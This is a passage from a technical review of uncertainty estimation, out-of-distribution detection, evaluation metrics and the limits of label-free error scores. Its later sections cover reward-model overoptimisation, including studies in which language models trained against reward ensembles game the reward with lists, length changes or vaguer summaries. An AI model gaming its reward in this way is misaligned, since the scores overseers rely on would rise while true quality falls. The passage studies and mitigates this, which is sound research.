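Even if the best rules differ in theory, the same methods could do well at every task in practice. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether they do, using fourteen uncertainty methods on images that several people had labelled. The repeated labels make it possible to compute the regret, as with the APPA-REAL age guesses. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10.

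For the regret task, they rejected images in order of epistemic estimate, highest first, and averaged the regret of the remaining images over all acceptance rates. They rescaled this average so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. For OOD detection, they computed the AUROC against a near set, which resembles the familiar images, and a far set. On the age data, the near set contains drawings, dolls, statues and animals that a face detector had misclassified as human faces, and the far set contains photographs of objects and places.

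On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of methods by OOD detection and by regret correlated at 0.18 for the near set and 0.04 for the far sets. The regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93, so unstable rankings don't explain the low correlations. On eight other classification data sets, DDU, which scores an image by the density of the training data at its features, had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921. It ranked 14th of 15 for regret, with a score of 0.949, close to random.

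The two rankings agreed better on the age data, with correlations of 0.64 for the near set and 0.47 for the far set. The table shows seven of the fourteen methods, with ranks in brackets:

| Method | AUROC, near set | AUROC, far set | Regret score (lower is better) | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.552 (12) | 0.670 (10) | 0.375 (1) | 8.27 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.675 (1) | 0.796 (2) | 0.486 (2) | 5.92 |
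| Evidential network | 0.644 (5) | 0.886 (1) | 0.719 (10) | 5.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.620 (9) | 0.628 (11) | 0.731 (11) | 5.87 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.563 (11) | 0.530 (12) | 0.791 (12) | 5.84 |
| NatPN | 0.480 (14) | 0.460 (13) | 0.874 (13) | 6.80 |
| DDU | 0.536 (13) | 0.223 (14) | 1.132 (14) | 5.89 |

How well OOD benchmarks work as a guide seems to depend more on the training labels than on whether the task is regression or classification. The age models had learned from all the guesses for each face, while the CIFAR-10 models had learned from one label per image. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the age models on only the median guess, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.02, almost the same as on CIFAR-10H.

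A few methods also strongly affect the correlations. The same three methods rank last, in the same order, for both regret and far-set detection. Without them, the far-set correlation drops from 0.47 to about −0.10. Leaving out PostNet raises the near-set correlation from 0.64 to about 0.91. With fourteen methods, any correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the difference between 0.18 and 0.64 could be chance.

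One data set of this kind can show that a method may do well at one task and badly at another, as PostNet and the evidential network did, but not how closely the tasks agree in regression generally. These models also predict a probability for each of 101 ages, which many regressors don't do. The regret comes only from test faces like those in training, because dolls have no true age. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether good OOD detectors find avoidable error on unfamiliar inputs that do have a true value.

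### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more broadly that detectors built from a trained classifier do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty measure how unsure it is about which known label to assign, and scores based on its features measure how far the input's features are from those of the training images. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

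In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, another case of feature collapse, and a standard feature distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. On the harder data sets, even this classifier couldn't clearly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might have done better.

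Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may not use the right ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The right choice therefore depends on p_ood, which is unknown. The fourteen methods also left information unused in the age data. They separated the near set from the familiar faces with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.675, whereas a simple classifier trained on both sets reached 0.98. Part of the classifier's success came from differences in image style.

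The best argument for OOD benchmarks is that some unfamiliar inputs have no right answer. Any age that a model predicts for a doll is useless, so the model should reject the doll however confident it is. In such cases, the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs. These benchmarks also need only unlabelled samples from each source, whereas measuring regret requires repeated labels, which most data sets lack.

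A benchmark can also combine the two aims. Suppose an input has probability w of being invalid, accepting an invalid input costs c, and the risk if it is valid is R. The expected cost of accepting it is then

(1 − w)R + wc

With a 10% chance that an image shows a doll, a penalty of 30 and a risk of 6, the weighted sum is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4. The decision depends on the density ratio through w and on the model's error through R.

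This defence is weaker for most of the shifts in regression benchmarks, because the shifted inputs still have true values that a model can predict accurately. For example, a heart in another phase of its beat still has a volume, and a flat in another city still has a price.

### Choosing a metric

Even for the single task of finding large errors, the choice of metric can decide which detector wins. An error-against-rejection curve shows the mean error of the accepted inputs as one rejects more and more of those with the highest scores. In the earlier cell-counting example, the errors were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20, and the detector had only the last two in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector puts the 20 on top but swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 5. The curves are:

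| Images rejected | First detector | Second detector | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.67 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.44 | 3.02 | 2.69 |

The rank correlation with the error is 0.9 for the first detector and 0.8 for the second, but the second has the lower average error. Rank correlation penalizes putting errors of 5 and 20 in the wrong order no more than errors of 1 and 2. The average doesn't settle the choice either, because someone who can recheck exactly two images should choose the first detector. A user who knows how many inputs can be rechecked should compare the curves at that number.

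A common summary of the curve is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which is the average gap between a detector's curve and the best possible one, divided by the mean error over all inputs. In the example it is 0.12 for the first detector and 0.05 for the second. An AUSE value is hard to interpret on its own. On data with constant noise, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found an AUSE of 0.59 even for the true distribution, because the size of the random error can't be predicted from the input.

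They recommend AUSE over rank correlation, partly because the rank correlations in their tests were all close to zero. But those correlations were probably miscalculated. On data with two possible outcomes per input, their ensemble had a nearly perfect AUSE of 0.007 but a reported rank correlation of −0.04. These can't both be right, because the errors there ranged from near 0 to about 1. The better reason to prefer AUSE is that it accounts for the size of the errors.

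The right score also depends on the loss. Suppose one prediction is always off by 3, and another is exactly right 80% of the time and off by 10 otherwise. The first has the larger expected absolute error (3 against 2), but the second has the larger expected squared error (20 against 9). Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show for classification that the uncertainty measure used to reject inputs should match the loss the user wants to reduce.

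PostNet ranked first for rescaled regret on the age data, even though its mean error was over two years larger than that of most other methods, because the rescaled score measures only how well a method orders its own errors. Without the rescaling, PostNet's average regret over all acceptance rates was 2.08 years, compared with 1.23 for Monte Carlo dropout. The rescaled score is suitable for studying uncertainty estimates, but the unscaled score is better for choosing a complete system.

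Calibration measures are needed when the value of the predicted uncertainty matters, as in setting interval widths or a fixed alarm threshold. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) groups predictions with similar predicted standard deviations, divides the gap between each group's typical error and its typical predicted standard deviation by the latter, and averages the results. A group with a predicted standard deviation of 2 and a typical error of 3 contributes 50% to that average.

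Calibration measures can also give conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) applied four correction methods to ensembles trained on 16 real data sets. In nearly every case, at least one metric improved while another got worse. They then damaged well-calibrated predictions by distorting both the means and the standard deviations. Several metrics that compare expected with observed frequencies wrongly showed an improvement on about half the data sets. ENCE and a measure that combines interval width with a penalty for low coverage were among the most reliable.

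Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had instead favoured a calibration error based on such frequencies, because it was stable on small test sets and easy to interpret. In this measure, however, predictions with too much uncertainty can cancel out those with too little. The same can happen between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so coverage has to be computed separately for each group.

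## What no score computed without labels can settle

Coverage, calibration and error curves all require true values for the new inputs. Without those values, two situations that call for opposite decisions can produce identical data.

### Two worlds with the same data

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on functions including a broken parabola, which equals x² except between x = 2.25 and x = 3.01, where it equals x² − 20. Suppose the training data have no noise and no inputs between 2.2 and 3.1. A smooth regressor fitted to them will predict about 6.25 at x = 2.5. That prediction is right if the true function is an ordinary parabola, but off by 20 if it is the broken one, whose value there is −13.75.

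The training data and the test input are identical in the two worlds, so any score computed from them, including ensemble spread, predicted noise and density, is identical too. If the method uses random numbers, the score has the same probability distribution in both worlds. Thousands of unlabelled inputs from the gap would not help, because they would also be the same in both. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe non-conformity as adherence to the joint distribution of inputs and true values, but at x = 2.5 their score can't depend on which value is true.

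In the PAGER experiment, the model had low uncertainty on out-of-support inputs between 2.2 and 2.7, although its predictions there were far off, and PAGER rated these inputs as moderate risk. If the training data included no points from the lowered stretch, PAGER would have given the same rating if the true function had been an ordinary parabola, and the rating would have been a false alarm. If the data did include points between 2.7 and 3.01, their labels showed the drop.

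Whatever a model predicts at x = 2.5, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least 20, so one of them is at least 10. If the tolerance is below 10, every prediction fails in at least one world. When a prediction is acceptable in the other world, a detector is wrong in one of the two whether it flags the prediction or passes it.

This argument rules out any label-free score that keeps both missed failures and false alarms low in the gap whatever the truth is. A detector could still safely flag a prediction of 50, which would be wrong in both worlds. A user who can tolerate false alarms can also reject every prediction in the gap and miss no failures there. The argument also doesn't establish how often functions break in this way, and a score can work well in practice if they rarely do.

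### Assumptions that restore some power

Suppose we know that the true function never changes by more than 7 per unit of x. At x = 2.2 the true value is 4.84, so at x = 2.5 it must lie between 2.74 and 6.94. At x = 3.1 the true value is 9.61, so at x = 2.5 it must also lie between 5.41 and 13.81. Both conditions hold only between 5.41 and 6.94, so a prediction of 6.25 is off by at most 0.84. But this guarantee depends on the slope limit. With a limit of 62, −13.75 would be possible again, and the training data are consistent with both limits.

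Another common assumption is that the relation between input and target stays the same. This helps when the new inputs come in different proportions but all occur in the training range. If small flats make up 10% of the labelled data and 40% of the new inputs, one can give each labelled small flat four times its normal weight and estimate the new average error. The assumption doesn't help in the gap, where there are no labelled examples to reweight. It holds in both parabola worlds, since each has the same function in training and use.

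One can also assume that future shifts will resemble past ones, as DEUP does when it learns from errors on withheld data. On the parabola, this could make matters worse. The model would predict accurately across every other short stretch that was withheld, so an error predictor would learn to predict small errors in gaps.

Finally, one can assign probabilities to the possible worlds, as Bayesian methods do with their priors. If the broken parabola has a 1% chance of being true and the ordinary one 99%, the prediction of 6.25 has an expected absolute error of 0.2. The data can't correct the 1%, because the same data are equally likely in both worlds.

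### Impossibility results

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from labelled data in one setting, the source, and are used in another, the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the best-known bound in this field, by Ben-David and collaborators. The error on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

- the model's error on the source
- the discrepancy, which is how much more two models of the chosen type can disagree on target inputs than on source inputs
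- the joint error, which is the combined error on source and target of the best single model of that type

The first two terms can be estimated without target labels, but the joint error can't. In the parabola example, if the models are all smooth curves, the discrepancy in the gap may be small, but the joint error is large in one world and zero in the other. If the models include broken parabolas, the joint error is zero in both worlds, but two models can agree on all the training data and differ by 20 in the gap, so the discrepancy is large. Either way, the bound can't guarantee that the prediction is accurate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists the main bounds in this field, and most of them contain a term that can't be estimated.

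The survey also covers a 2010 impossibility theorem by Ben-David and colleagues for classification with two classes. It shows that unlabelled target data are not enough for any method to guarantee success, even if the relation between input and label is unchanged and the joint error is small. The error can exceed one half, which is worse than guessing. The parabola example with both kinds of model also meets these two conditions.

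Some methods train a network to produce features that look the same for source and target inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this can't create labels where the source has none. If a network gave x = 2.5 the same features as x = 2.2, x = 2.5 would no longer look unfamiliar, but the true output there would still be unknown.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves an impossibility result for detectors that learn only from familiar data, in a setting where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. These detectors can be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance only if the model class contains every possible function, except perhaps the one that calls every input unfamiliar. If any other function is missing, there is a case where the class contains no good detector.

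Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that one amount of training data be enough for every case, several of the negative results become positive. This doesn't affect the two-worlds argument, because even a perfect OOD detector would flag x = 2.5 in both worlds.

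### When an optimiser chooses the inputs

In many applications, people search for inputs with good predictions rather than sampling inputs at random. A chemist may screen thousands of alloys for the one with the highest predicted value. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest prediction is then the one the model overestimates most. Its average overestimate is 0.56 with two candidates, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand. Selection alone creates this bias, because the model is unbiased over the candidates as a whole.

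If the candidates' true values vary as much as the errors do, on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Rare but very large errors make this worse, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of their "catastrophic" effects. An optimiser that can construct new inputs, instead of choosing from a list, can also move far from the training data, where no labels constrain the predictions.

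The most studied example is the reward model, a regressor that scores the outputs of a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. If it gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)), so a response that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of n responses. Either way, the score can keep rising while the true quality falls, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

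### Ensembles of reward models in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the "true" quality of any response. They compared three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

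Suppose three ensemble members score a response at 2.0, 2.1 and 5.2. The mean is 3.1, the minimum is 2.0, and the mean minus half the variance is also about 2.0. The two cautious rules remove most of the effect of one member's overestimate. But if all three members give the response 5.2, every rule returns 5.2, whatever the response's true quality.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either cautious rule. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

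Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more negative conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models on each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on both tasks with preference data, two reward models with different base models gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Ensembles were more useful when they combined reward models with different base models. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original model's responses 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with one shared base model and 90% for ensembles with different ones.

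Even the more diverse ensembles had errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes that all members rewarded, including these:

- In a dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it that can be wrong.

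Training may have moved the outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. As an evaluator, a large reward model trained on the same preference data detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did, so it probably shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

The two studies are compatible. In the first, the labels came from another reward model, which may have been easier to imitate than people are, and averaging five copies could remove much of the remaining error. With human labels, the error that the copies shared was evidently larger.

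### What later work found

Several proposals from 2026 still treat disagreement as the main warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) notes that an optimiser that maximises the mean score quickly finds responses that only some members overrate. Discounting should help with those responses, but not with ones that all members overrate.

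*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a response 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. This is the two-worlds argument with judges in place of training data.

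They also work out how much averaging helps. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

In one of their tests, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Using models from different developers may not solve this, since Afrin and Shihab cite 2025 work that found correlated errors across large model families.

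In best-of-K selection, the winner's score provably overestimates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, plus any constant offset. The term v is a bound on the spread of the judges' mean error, and the proof assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples log K, so the square-root term grows by a factor of 1.7. But v includes the error the judges share, so computing the bound requires some outside measure of quality.

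In a test on school mathematics problems, five judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model. The full ensemble clearly overestimated less than single judges did, and it chose slightly better answers. No way of weighting the judges was measurably better than the plain mean. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for only 10%.

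Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses instead of disagreement. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error on a new response measures how atypical that response is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best number of responses and then at 512:

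| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder problems) | BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the reward model made results worse there.

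This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the method assumes that atypical responses with high scores are usually bad. That was true on these tasks, but the penalty would also reject an unusual correct answer. Accuracy also depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 responses was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8, and choosing the better weight requires correct answers to check against.

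*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model needs to be reliable in the regions that optimisation moves towards, not only on data that is already labelled. Those regions have the fewest labels until someone collects more.

### Auditing accepted predictions

A single measurement at x = 2.5 would show which of the two parabolas is correct. A model in regular use receives too many inputs to measure the true value for each one, but a random sample can give an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose an auditor obtains the true values for 300 randomly chosen accepted inputs and finds no failures. If the failure rate among accepted inputs were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.00994. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. With one failure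 in the sample, the limit would be about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes nothing about the model, the score or the smoothness of the true function. But the sample must be random, the user must fix the tolerance and the acceptance threshold beforehand, and the measured values must be correct. Like the coverage of conformal intervals, the limit applies only to the average failure rate over inputs like those sampled, so a small group of them may fail much more often. If the inputs change, the user must repeat the audit.

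An audit of ordinary inputs is weak evidence about inputs that an optimiser selects. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 0.5% of responses, scoring them above all others. An audit of 300 random responses has a 22% chance of including none of them, but an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of picking one. The auditor should therefore sample from the selected responses, and repeat this whenever the search becomes more extensive.

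Afrin and Shihab developed a certificate that uses measured variance to bound the winner's overestimate for any number of candidates. It was uninformative with 80 labelled pairs of responses, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs. A simple audit of the selected responses needs only a few hundred labels because it covers one selection procedure.

Using a stronger model in place of true labels brings back the original problem. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but independence is hard to establish. The rank correlation between Afrin and Shihab's two reference models was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models did not agree on which responses were better.

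### Letting the score choose what to label

A warning score can make labelling more efficient by directing it to inputs where failures are likely. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and passes the other 9,000. The user labels 200 flagged inputs and finds 40 failures, then labels 100 passed inputs and finds one. The failure rate in the labelled sample is 41/300, or 13.7%. This is far too high an estimate for all 10,000 inputs because flagged inputs make up two-thirds of the sample but only a tenth of the total.

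To correct this, one weights each labelled input by the number of inputs it represents, which is 5 for a flagged input and 90 for a passed one. The estimated failure rate is then

(40 × 5 + 1 × 90) / 10,000 = 2.9%

Using the labelled sample to set interval widths or train an error predictor requires the same weights. Without them, the flagged inputs would have too much influence.

This estimate is uncertain because almost a third of it comes from a single failure among the passed inputs. With one failure in 100, the failure rate among passed inputs could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. A user who mainly wants to know about missed failures should use more of the labels on passed inputs. If the user labels only flagged inputs, they can't estimate how many failures the detector missed, however they weight the results.

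Directed labelling also depends on how well the score tracks the model's error. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement improved language reward models no more than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suggested that this was because all the ensemble members came from the same pretrained model.
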